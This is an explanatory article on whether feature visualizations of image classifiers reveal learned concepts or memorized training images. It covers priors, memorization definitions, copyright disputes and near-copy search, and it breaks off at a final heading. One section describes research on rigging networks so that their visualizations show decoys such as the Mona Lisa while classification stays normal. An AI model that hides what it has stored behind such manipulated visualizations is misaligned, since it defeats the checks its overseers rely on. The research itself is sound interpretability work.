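# Telling learned concepts from memorized training examples in optimized images and texts

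## What an optimized explanation is and what it might show

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that training sets using a collection of examples. An image classifier computes layers of intermediate numbers from a photograph's pixels, then outputs a score for each class of object it can recognize. Engineers don't decide what the intermediate numbers represent. To find out, researchers pick one part of the network, called a unit, and search for the input that makes it respond most strongly. The unit may be a single neuron, a channel (one neuron repeated at every position in the image), the score for a class, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of many neurons).

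An optimized explanation is the picture or text that such a search produces. People use it to infer what the unit's response represents, but that inference can be wrong. A picture of a face might mean that the unit responds to faces in general. The picture might also be close to one photograph from the training set, or get most of its appearance from whatever kept the search near realistic images.

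*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain angle. With an artificial network, experimenters don't have to guess which images to try, because they can use calculus to find the change to each pixel that would raise the response. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced this search in 2009 under the name activation maximization. It is also called feature visualization when applied to images to interpret a unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends it to the internal features of diffusion models, the standard kind of image generator.

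### How the search works

Write $a(x)$ for the unit's activation when the network receives the input $x$. The search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

and the usual way to look is gradient ascent. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

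where $\epsilon$ is the step size. Training uses the same machinery with the roles swapped, since there the examples stay fixed and the weights move. The landscape has many peaks and the climb ends on whichever is nearby, although in practice different random starts often lead to similar pictures.

Run exactly as described, the search produces something close to television static. When Nguyen and colleagues maximized the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, a standard image classifier, they got a fine-grained pattern that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would. Part of the reason is that photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays, and nothing in the objective keeps the search among them. The gradient also contributes. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) points to layers that skip pixels or pool small patches, which create checkerboard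 patterns in the gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that the gradient often has large high-frequency components, whereas natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Adversarial examples have the same cause. For example, a change too small to matter to a person can make a network label a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich.

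The repair is to subtract a penalty for looking unnatural:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

Any constraint that does this job is a prior. The simplest priors encode crude facts about photographs. Total variation penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect, but also softens real edges. Jitter randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so the optimization doesn't favor patterns that work only at one exact pixel alignment. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees and rescaling of up to five percent.

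A stronger prior is a second network. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took a generator $G$ that turns a short code $y$ into a realistic image, and searched over codes instead of pixels:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big(a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\big)$$

with a small $\lambda$ of 0.005. The search can now reach only images that the generator can paint, and the results look almost like photographs. Work on priors has not stopped there. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match the statistics of real images inside the network, because in their view current methods still often give repetitive patterns that people cannot make sense of.

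The word "prior" comes from probability, and the connection is worth a few lines of algebra. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask which distribution reaches a given average activation while departing as little as possible from $p$, with departure measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The answer is

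$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard to push for activation and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take logarithms, and the single most probable image under $q$ turns out to be the one that maximizes $a(x) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$. That is the penalized search again, with $R(x) = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$. So a penalty amounts to a claim about what natural images are like, and an error in the claim ends up in the picture. The search also returns a peak of $q$, which need not look like a typical draw from it. Zhou and colleagues count both as biases of activation maximization.

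### Why researchers synthesize at all

An easier way to learn about a unit is to run the training images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. Nguyen and colleagues list the drawbacks in their survey. The training set may not be available, and the most informative image may not be in it. The usual selection of the top nine images may show only one of several things the unit responds to. A photograph also contains many things at once. *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretability, describes a channel whose top images show a dog with a tennis ball, which leaves unclear whether the dog, the ball or the pair activates the channel.

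Synthesis can separate the causes of a behavior from things that merely accompany those causes, an advantage Olah and colleagues point out. The search adds only what raises the activation or fits the prior, so if the image made for a "lawn mower" unit includes grass, that is some evidence that grass itself contributes to the response.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports an experiment in which people saw synthetic or natural images that strongly activated a unit, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it more. They did well above chance with synthetic images and better still with natural ones. Natural images therefore seem more useful than synthetic ones for predicting how a unit behaves on ordinary photographs.

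The top training images are inherently flawed evidence for telling learned concepts from memorized examples, because they are training images whatever the unit has learned. An optimized image can be anything the prior allows, so a close match to one particular training photograph is some evidence of memorization. The strength of that evidence depends on the prior. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum from no regularization, which produces adversarial patterns, to the dataset itself. The closer a method is to the dataset end, the more its output will look like training data for reasons unrelated to the unit.

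### Five readings of one picture

Suppose a classifier has learned a thousand classes, including "lipstick", from about a thousand photographs per class. A researcher optimizes an image to maximize the lipstick score, using a generator as a prior, and gets a red lipstick with a slanted tip in a gold tube, on a white background, with a shadow falling to the left.

The hopeful interpretation is that the unit has learned a concept that lipsticks share, the slanted waxy tip rising out of a tube. If so, it would respond to a lipstick of any color or brand, including those in held-out data, which are photographs from the same source that were not used in training.

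The picture may instead be a class representative, which shows what the training photographs labeled "lipstick" have in common without matching any of them. Often, this is also the concept of a lipstick. But if most of those photographs came from shop catalogues, they also share a white background, and the unit may be responding to the whiteness as much as to the lipstick. The picture would then represent the class accurately but be a poor guide to how the unit responds to a lipstick on a bathroom shelf.

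The picture could also be a near-copy of a training photograph, with the same gold tube, angle and shadow, and even the same scratch on the cap. Separate photographs of lipsticks resemble one another to some degree, so identifying a near-copy requires a measure of similarity and a baseline to show that the match is closer than chance would explain.

A fourth possibility is that the unit is responsible for little of what is visible. It may respond only to a red wedge, while the generator, which has learned from photographs that red wedges of this shape sit in gold tubes, adds the rest. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this risk: with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether a visual feature comes from the prior or from the network under study. The grass under the lawn mower may also come from the prior. Cruder priors can contribute too. Some researchers have started the search from an average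 of real training images, and others have penalized the distance between patches of the output and the nearest patches in a database cut from the training data. In both cases, the researchers themselves introduce training material into the picture. A generator could even supply a near-copy of a photograph that it memorized and the classifier never saw.

Finally, the picture may be an adversarial artifact, an input that strongly activates the unit although a person sees nothing of the supposed concept in it. Nobody would mistake static that strongly activates a lipstick unit for an explanation. But a picture can mislead if it looks like a lipstick while most of the activation comes from a faint texture laid over it. Something similar may be common, since Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that ordinary networks process feature visualizations largely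 along different internal paths from natural images.

These readings can all be true of the same image, with the tip reflecting the concept, the tube reflecting the prior and the texture being an artifact. The strength of the activation does little to distinguish them. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a synthesized image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a similar result for a model of brain responses. Among several runs aimed at a face-selective region, the image with the clearest face did not produce the highest activation.

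### Resemblance, dependence and storage

Calling the near-copy "memorized" can mean that it resembles a training example, that it depends on that example having been in the training set, or that the example is stored in the weights. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

An output can resemble a training photograph without depending on it, and the reverse is also possible. A researcher can check resemblance by comparing the two pictures, without using the network. Dependence is causal, meaning that the output would have been different if the photograph had been missing from training.

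An optimized image can closely resemble a training photograph while depending very little on it. Suppose a cosmetics company's logo appears in thousands of the training photographs, and the logo on the optimized lipstick matches the one in photograph 412 almost pixel for pixel. If the model were retrained without photograph 412, the same logo would still appear, because thousands of other photographs contain it. There are real cases of this in text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that models still completed word for word after filtering had removed matching text from the training data, including a run of the alphabet and a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office.

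Suppose that exactly one training photograph shows a green lipstick, shot through a glass of water. The search returns a green smear with a bent streak of gold that looks like no photograph in the set. If the network is retrained without the lipstick photograph, the search no longer returns the smear. The output exists only because of that photograph but does not resemble it. The closest measured parallel concerns a classifier's answers, not its optimized images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, in which the presence of a single training image noticeably raised the network's accuracy on a single test image. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 appeared in only one pair. The images in most pairs are obviously similar, so the resemblance here is loose rather than absent.

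People often assume, without noticing, that an output that resembles a training example depends on that example. A common test for text gives a model the opening of a training passage and counts the passage as memorized if the model continues it exactly. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that this test measures the effect of training on the passage only if the model would have failed without that training. This assumption is reasonable for a long and intricate passage, but may not be for a short or predictable one. An image of a red lipstick on a white background is probably closer to the predictable kind.

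Storage is the most disputed of the three. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. They distinguish this from extraction, where a user deliberately gets the model to generate the copy, and from regurgitation, where the model generates it regardless of the user's intent. They consider both to be symptoms of memorization already in the weights. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist quoted in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), argues similarly that if a large and unique enough passage comes out, the model must have stored it somewhere.

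Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, dispute what such a recovery proves. They accept that weights carry information about the training data, but object that every practical attack also uses outside knowledge, such as the opening words of the book or a model of what natural images look like. They argue that information which can be recovered only with such help is not a copy in the way a PDF is. They compare it to reconstructing what a person saw from a brain scan. The scan carries information about the image, but software trained on natural pictures fills in much of the result, and nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy. The economist Tyler Cowen made a cruder version of the point when he said that you can read today's newspaper off a toothpick if you measure it in just the right way. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote this and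 reject it, because a toothpick has no relation to the newspaper, while a model produces some outputs far more readily than others because of what it was trained on.

Courts have disagreed in a similar way. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports a ruling of 11 November 2025 that memorizing song lyrics in a language model is itself an act of reproduction. A week earlier, England's High Court held in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) that an image generator's weights store no copies of the photographs used to train it (passage reproduced in Wiggin, 2025). Getty has since gone to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

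The objection about outside help is a serious one for optimized explanations, because a trained generator is the kind of outside help that Haviv and colleagues describe. In principle, one can control for this by running the same search with the same prior on a classifier that never saw the photograph. If the search still produces the photograph, the prior or the other training pictures supplied it. If it no longer does, information specific to that photograph reached the first classifier's weights.

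### Counterfactual memorization

The idea of leaving an example out has a standard formula. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a training example $x$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'), x)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ and $S'$ are random subsets of the training data with and without $x$, and $M(f, x)$ measures how well the model $f$ does on $x$. The averages are over the choice of subset and the randomness of training. If models trained on the green lipstick label it correctly 90 percent of the time and models trained without it do so 20 percent of the time, its score is 0.7. The formula adapts an earlier one for classifiers, which Feldman and Zhang state for the removal of one example from the full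 training set. The adapted formula remains in use, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it.

The definition gives low scores to some texts that might be expected to score high. In a collection of news articles, Zhang and colleagues found a score of 0.65 for an odd old announcement printed entirely in capitals. Two notices about stock options, which differed in little more than the company and the figures, scored about 0.036 each. A model may well be able to reproduce the template of those notices exactly, but removing one notice from the training data has little effect because the others remain. Copies of a text can therefore lower its score while making it easier to extract. A low score can also mean that the model never learned the example, as was the case for the hardest texts in the study.

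Another limitation is that the formula measures how well the model does on $x$ itself, whereas for an optimized image such as the lipstick picture, we want to know how much the image changes when $x$ is left out of training. Feldman and Zhang's measure of influence comes closer because it tracks the effect of one training example on the model's answer for a different input. But it is based on correct answers to given inputs, so applying it to an image that the search produces requires deciding what counts as a change in that image.

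### Between concept and copy

The concept and the copy, treated so far as separate outcomes, are the ends of a range. Suppose the lipstick unit responds strongly to forty photographs of a single product, taken in one studio on one afternoon with small changes of angle. It has learned something narrower than lipsticks in general but broader than one photograph. Leaving out any one of the forty would change the unit very little, but leaving out all forty might change it completely, so a test of dependence can give different results depending on how many photographs are removed. If the group is widened to every lipstick of that brand, then to every lipstick in a gold tube, the unit moves toward a concept, with no obvious point at which it becomes one. Cooper and Grimmelmann make a related point about whole models, all of which learn something about their training data, when they call memorization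 "a difference in degree".

The search makes the range harder to see because it finds only the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Olah and colleagues note that optimization generally yields one extremely positive example, while a dataset also shows what activates a unit weakly and moderately. A unit could respond to every lipstick in the training set and in held-out data, yet respond most strongly to one photograph that training happened to fit especially closely. Activation maximization might then return a near-copy of that photograph, even though the unit works well as a lipstick detector for nearly every input it receives.

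## Tests made on feature visualizations themselves

In their 2016 paper on using a generator as the prior, Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the resulting pictures were copies of training photographs. Copying was a risk because of how the generator was trained. CaffeNet, the classifier they studied, reduces a photograph to a code of 4,096 numbers at its sixth layer, and the generator learned to reverse that step. Given the code for an ImageNet photograph, it had to produce an image that was close to the original in both pixels and internal features, and realistic enough to fool another network that was learning to spot fakes. So for any training photograph, there should be a code from which the generator produces at least a rough version of it. The search for a lipstick picture moves through these codes and could end at one that belongs to a real photograph.

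### Looking for the closest photograph

For each synthetic picture of a class, the researchers retrieved the closest training photograph of that class by Euclidean distance, searching once in raw pixels and once in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. Pixel distance is small only when two images line up almost exactly, while distance in a deep layer can also be small when both show the same kind of object in a similar pose. The researchers compared the retrieved photographs with the synthetic pictures side by side and reported no evidence of memorization.

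This result is weaker than it sounds. Nguyen and colleagues compared the pictures by eye and set no distance at which a match would count as a copy, so the check has no known error rate. They could have estimated one by planting some copies and counting how many the check caught. They also didn't measure how close held-out lipstick photographs come to their nearest training photographs, which is the baseline that calibrated similarity tests use. All eight internal spaces belong to CaffeNet, so comparisons in its deep layers ignore any detail that CaffeNet discards, whether the two pictures share that detail or differ in it.

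The nearest photograph in the whole training set is always at least as close as the nearest in one class, although the paper describes searching within one class as a much harder test. A search within one class can miss a copied photograph, which could easily be under a neighboring label, since ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Restricting the search does keep out irrelevant matches, such as any object on a white background.

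*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up from the same year, reproduced the method and found a looser kind of resemblance. The generated pictures closely matched the nine training photographs that most strongly activate the class unit. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, both sets showed a close-up of a single plant against green, whereas random cardoon photographs from the training set varied much more. Different starting points mostly led to the same composition. The pictures are therefore somewhere between a learned concept and a copy of a training example, because they represent the narrow type of cardoon photograph that activates the unit most strongly.

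### Changing what the network learned from

Even when a picture copies nothing, its appearance may come partly or largely from the generator. To find out how much, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half made of altered photographs. They altered the photographs for the first network by cutting each into quarters and reassembling it in random order, for the second by swapping the color channels, and for the third by blurring. They then visualized all three networks with the same generator.

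The units for ordinary classes mostly produced coherent, sharp pictures with natural colors, while the units for altered classes produced cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out detail. Since the generator was the same throughout, the differences must have come from the classifiers. The experiment is also valuable because the researchers knew in advance something that each unit should show, which is rare in this field. However, it doesn't distinguish learned concepts from memorized examples, because a unit that had memorized one cut-up photograph would also have produced a cut-up picture.

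The result also depends on how hard the prior pulls. The Plug & Play paper makes that adjustable by giving the prior and the class separate weights. At each step, the image $x$ changes by

$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) + \eta$$

where $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image. The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image toward something that looks like a photograph of anything at all, the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it toward the chosen class $c$, and $\eta$ is random noise that keeps the search exploring. In practice Nguyen and colleagues applied the rule to the generator's codes instead of to pixels. For the class "planetarium", with $\epsilon_1$ at zero, the search stayed on one picture. With a small value it wandered from one planetarium to another. With a large value the prior overrode the class signal and the search drifted among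 generic images. A picture from that last setting would look fine and have almost nothing to do with the unit.

The original study also examined why the pictures for some classes showed no whole object. Pictures for dog classes, for example, often showed blobs of fur instead of a dog on four legs. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were too varied. They took five such classes (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest) and moved the canonical photographs, those showing the object in a standard view, into five new classes. After training on all 1,005 classes, the pictures for the new classes showed whole buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet. The pictures for the old classes showed much the same fragments as before. Canonical views had made up only 2 percent of the school bus photographs and 18 percent of the cup photographs,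 compared with 29 percent for lipstick and 49 percent for brambling, a bird whose pictures had come out well.

This is good evidence that the pictures follow the make-up of the class, as a class representative should. The experiment also created, apparently by accident, ideal conditions for memorization. Two percent of a class of about 1,300 photographs is roughly 26, and the researchers used data augmentation, which alters existing images, to bring each class back up to about 1,300. The canonical school bus unit therefore learned from about 26 photographs, each in about 50 versions. A search for near-copies would have been much more informative here than in the lipstick case, but the paper doesn't report one.

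### Recognizable pictures from overfitted networks

The experiment that comes closest to testing memorization used networks that had clearly overfitted. Nguyen and colleagues trained one network on 10 percent of ImageNet and another on 25 percent. Both classified all of their training photographs correctly, but only 20.2 and 31.5 percent, respectively, of the validation photographs, which they had not trained on. The network trained on all the data scored 79.5 percent on its training photographs and 57.4 percent on validation. All three received the same number of training updates, so the network with the smallest training set trained on each photograph about ten times as often as the network with the full set.

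The overfitted networks produced worse pictures than the well-trained one, but people could still recognize what the pictures showed. This was true of the 10 percent network, which misclassified four out of five new photographs. One would hope to see a clear picture of a lipstick from a unit that has learned what lipsticks have in common, so anyone judging by the pictures alone would have credited this network with concepts that it mostly failed to apply.

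The generator probably explains part of this. It had learned from all of ImageNet, including the 90 percent that the smaller network never saw, so it could produce a complete image of a lipstick for a unit with only a rough preference for one. The units may also have learned roughly what each class looks like from the hundred or so photographs they did see. The networks' accuracy of 20.2 percent is far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among a thousand classes, so they had done more than memorize. A cleaner test would use a network trained on shuffled labels, which could do no better than chance on new photographs.

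Over the first 200,000 training steps of a normal network, the pictures grew clearer as validation accuracy rose. Pictures for the "swimming trunks" unit at first showed people against blue ocean and shifted to the clothing itself only at around 300,000 steps, so the unit seems to have moved from the class's usual surroundings toward the concept. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that picture quality correlates with accuracy, but the correlation did not hold across networks or across classes. GoogLeNet and ResNet are more accurate than CaffeNet but gave worse pictures, perhaps because the generator had learned to decode only CaffeNet's codes. Within CaffeNet, the classes with the lowest accuracy gave pictures as good as those with the highest.

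### Pictures detached from normal behavior

Everything so far assumes that the picture reflects what the network does with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which it doesn't. They added a small classifier to Inception-V1, a standard image network, to distinguish photographs from the images that occur during a search. It was right 99.49 percent of the time on held-out images. Let $z$ be 1 for a photograph and 0 for a search image, let $f$ be the activation of the original unit, and let $d$ be that of a decoy. The manipulated unit outputs

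$$a = \max(0,\, d - kz) + \max(0,\, f + kz - k)$$

where $k$ is a constant larger than either activation. On a photograph the left term is zero and the right term equals $f$, so the network behaves normally. During a search the right term is zero and the left equals $d$, so the search climbs the decoy. With a suitable decoy, the visualization showed the Mona Lisa. When the researchers rerouted the whole last layer so that every class displayed another class's picture, accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

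They also did this without a classifier. Optimizing an image pushes activations far beyond anything a photograph produces, so they added filters to ResNet-50 that activate only above a threshold no photograph reaches. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer became nearly identical, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

The Mona Lisa is a difficult case for any test of memorization. The researchers stored it in the weights, so a similarity search would correctly flag it, but the network never uses it when classifying photographs. A developer could use the same trick to hide memorized photographs behind tidy pictures of a class. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a later attack that steers the picture for ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit toward a Dalmatian and reduces the network's accuracy less than a rival method called ProxPulse.

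The evidence from ordinary networks is more worrying, because most researchers study networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues measured the rank correlation, in each layer of Inception-V1, between the activations for a photograph of a class and those for the visualization of that class. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, the activations for a crocodile visualization were no more similar to those for a crocodile photograph than to those for a photograph of a flower or a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third.

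In a trained ResNet-50, 0.69 percent of the channels were silent, meaning that they did not activate for any image in the ImageNet training set. Their visualizations look no different from those of channels that do activate. Silent channels might make a useful baseline for near-copy tests, since a match between one of their visualizations and a training photograph would most likely come from the prior or from chance.

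In the theoretical part of their paper, Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on what anyone can infer from a unit's peak response. If a researcher knows a unit's lowest and highest responses and the inputs that produce them, guessing the midpoint of those responses for every other input is wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error. The proof uses two units that reach their minimum at the same input and their maximum at the same input. Between those inputs, one unit stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs, while the other climbs immediately and reaches its maximum by halfway. Their responses at the halfway input differ by the full range, so any single guess is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. A better guarantee is possible only for extremely simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in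 one variable.

A unit that responds to every lipstick and a unit that responds only to a single photograph of one can peak at the same image, so that image can't show which unit memorized the photograph. Showing both units held-out lipsticks would distinguish them. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but leaves open whether feature visualizations are useful on typical units. People do better than chance when they use synthetic images to predict a unit's response, and Geirhos and colleagues say they don't consider feature visualization a dead end.

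*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds to the finding about processing paths. Its method starts from a real photograph $x_0$ instead of noise, and penalizes the search for moving away from that photograph in an intermediate layer $f_\ell$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - \lambda \lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0) \rVert\big)$$

(The full version also applies the same random crops and noise to both images.) Conventional visualizations again scored badly on path similarity. Accentuated photographs scored well, and with the right $\lambda$ they correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another. This suggests that the problem comes from where the optimization starts and how far it moves from there, not from optimizing images in general. But accentuation doesn't help find copies of training images, because its output resembles a real photograph by construction.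 It can also add features that weren't in the photograph. Accentuating "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana produces bus-like features, although the iguana strongly *inhibits* that unit.

### Resemblance by design

Some recent methods get clearer pictures by bringing real images into the objective itself. VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, barely maximizes activation at all. For a class unit, it picks 50 random training photographs of the class as references. Each channel of the network gives one activation per position in the image, and VITAL sorts these from smallest to largest, for the references and for the picture under construction. It then changes the picture to reduce

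$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(z_{(i)} - \bar{r}_{(i)}\big)^2$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the picture's $i$-th smallest activation in the channel, $\bar{r}_{(i)}$ is the average of the $i$-th smallest activations in the references, and $n$ is the number of positions. For a unit inside the network, the references are the training patches that activate it most, and VITAL weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit.

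VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognize than those from MACO, a leading earlier method. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the class of 66.6 percent of VITAL's pictures for ResNet-50, compared with 12.9 percent of MACO's and 69.1 percent of real ImageNet photographs. But VITAL builds in some resemblance to the training set, so finding it reveals little about the unit. VITAL seems unlikely to copy a whole photograph, because sorting discards the position of each activation and averaging blends 50 photographs. Colors and textures are more likely to carry over. Görgün and colleagues noticed what they call signs of overfitting in the pineapple class, where pictures for an important unit showed groups of fruit because many training photographs do. These pictures represent the class with some of its context, and nothing suggests a stored photograph.

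The paper's supplement shows how much the pictures depend on the references. When Görgün and colleagues mixed 20 images from other classes into the references, CLIP's accuracy on the pictures fell from 66.6 to 47.3 percent. ResNet-50 itself still assigned 99.9 percent of the pictures to the intended class, so its classifications did not reveal that they had become markedly worse likenesses.

They also tried references from the test set, and CLIP's accuracy fell only to 61.6 percent. This version would suit a study of memorization better because the references no longer include training photographs. If the output still closely resembled a training photograph, the references could not be the cause, provided that the test set contained no duplicates of that photograph. The VITAL paper doesn't report such a comparison. The Plug & Play paper, Geirhos and colleagues and *Feature Accentuation* don't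 repeat the 2016 search for near-copies either.

Other methods use diffusion models as priors. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt so that Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights stay fixed, produces a picture that strongly activates the chosen unit of a classifier. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* objects that restricting the search to prompts loses information about the unit, and proposes EnergyDPS, a method meant to avoid this loss. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the network under study is itself a diffusion model, and the search starts from an image made by steering the model with the feature being visualized. The starting image can therefore already contain whatever the model has memorized in connection with that feature.

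### When the generator has memorized a photograph

The Plug & Play paper notes that adversarial training, in which a generator learns by trying to fool another network, can lead it to over-memorize some kinds of image. Suppose a generator has memorized one lipstick photograph, $m$, and therefore gives it a much higher probability than other lipstick images. In the penalized search, which maximizes $a(x) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$, the photograph beats another image $x$ whenever

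$$\log \frac{p(m)}{p(x)} > \beta\,\big(a(x) - a(m)\big)$$

So the search can return $m$ even if the unit responds more strongly to $x$, provided the generator is biased strongly enough toward $m$. A researcher who then found $m$ in the training set would have learned something about the generator but might well attribute it to the classifier.

The near-copy would still carry some information about the unit. The search produced a lipstick rather than a school bus, out of all the images the generator has memorized, so the unit presumably has some preference for lipsticks. But the near-copy can't show that the unit has any special connection to this photograph.

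The inequality also suggests checking the source of the near-copy by raising $\beta$, which weakens the prior. If other lipsticks soon replace the near-copy, it probably came from the generator. If it persists, the unit may respond most strongly to that photograph, although the search could also be stuck on a local maximum. Another check is to keep the classifier but use a generator trained without the photograph. If the near-copy still appears, it more likely comes from the classifier.

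Nguyen and colleagues already had most of what this requires. They used their generator, trained on ImageNet, to visualize a classifier trained on MIT Places, a collection of 2.5 million photographs of scenes, and got realistic pictures. The generator could not have memorized a Places photograph unless it was also in ImageNet, so a near-copy of one would have suggested that the classifier was the source. But they reported no search for the nearest Places photographs.

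## Searching the training set for near-copies

To check an optimized image for copying, an auditor chooses a distance measure for images, finds the closest training image, and decides whether the two are too close. The distance measure determines which copies the search can find. Finding the closest image only takes computing time. Deciding whether it is too close requires a null distribution, which is the distribution the distance to the closest training image would have if the model had copied nothing.

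### Choosing a distance

The simplest distance compares pixels. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are images with $d$ pixel values each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02 on this measure. Shifting or mirroring it usually moves it much further, so a search in pixels misses such copies. It also raises false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, nearly all the matches closer than 0.05 were blue skies or green landscapes. With larger images, gray backgrounds caused the same trouble, so Nasr and colleagues cut each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of tiles. A lipstick on a white background would need similar treatment, because most of its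 pixels match those of any other object on white.

Distances in a classifier's deep layers, which the 2016 search on feature visualizations also used, are less sensitive to shifts and color changes. But a good class representative is close to many training photographs by this measure, and the distances may not reflect a scratch on the cap that would identify one particular lipstick.

Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, designed SSCD specifically to find copies. They define two images as copies only if both come from the same original picture, which excludes two separate photographs of one lipstick. SSCD is a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, called a descriptor, usually 512 of them. During training, Pizzi and colleagues gave it altered versions of each photograph, with crops, flips, blurring, changed colors,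 and added text or emoji. One part of the training objective rewards similar descriptors for versions of the same photograph. Another part pushes the descriptors of different photographs apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \min_{j}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert$$

Here $z_i$ is the descriptor of image $i$, and $j$ runs over images made from other photographs. The penalty grows quickly when two descriptors nearly coincide, so even photographs of two similar lipsticks should have descriptors some distance apart. Pizzi and colleagues also blended pairs of photographs and pasted parts of one into another, to train the network on partial copies. On a benchmark with a million reference images, SSCD had an average precision of 56.8 out of 100, compared with 13.1 for the general-purpose method it builds on.

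Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD is imprecise on images made entirely of text, can mistake different photographs of the same scene for copies, and often misses copied material that fills only a small part of a collage. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection cleaned with SSCD, reports false positives among images that share a template, as product photographs often do.

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared ten descriptors on ten datasets and found that none was best on all of them. When altered objects or backgrounds from one photograph were pasted into another, SSCD scored 67.0 at finding the source, while Swin, an ordinary classifier, scored 24.5. But at finding other photographs of the same Oxford landmark, Swin scored 40.1 and SSCD 30.2.

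They also identified a geometric problem that affects any whole-image distance. Suppose a generated picture $g$ contains a car copied from photograph $c$ and a tree copied from photograph $t$. Distances obey the triangle inequality,

$$d(c,t) \le d(g,c) + d(g,t)$$

so if $g$ is very close to both sources, the sources must be close to each other, even though they have nothing in common. Since they are in fact far apart, $g$ has to be far from at least one of them, and the search misses that copy. Somepalli and colleagues' solution was to split each descriptor into chunks, compare matching chunks, and keep the highest similarity. The car can then match in one chunk and the tree in another.

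### The ratio rule and duplicates

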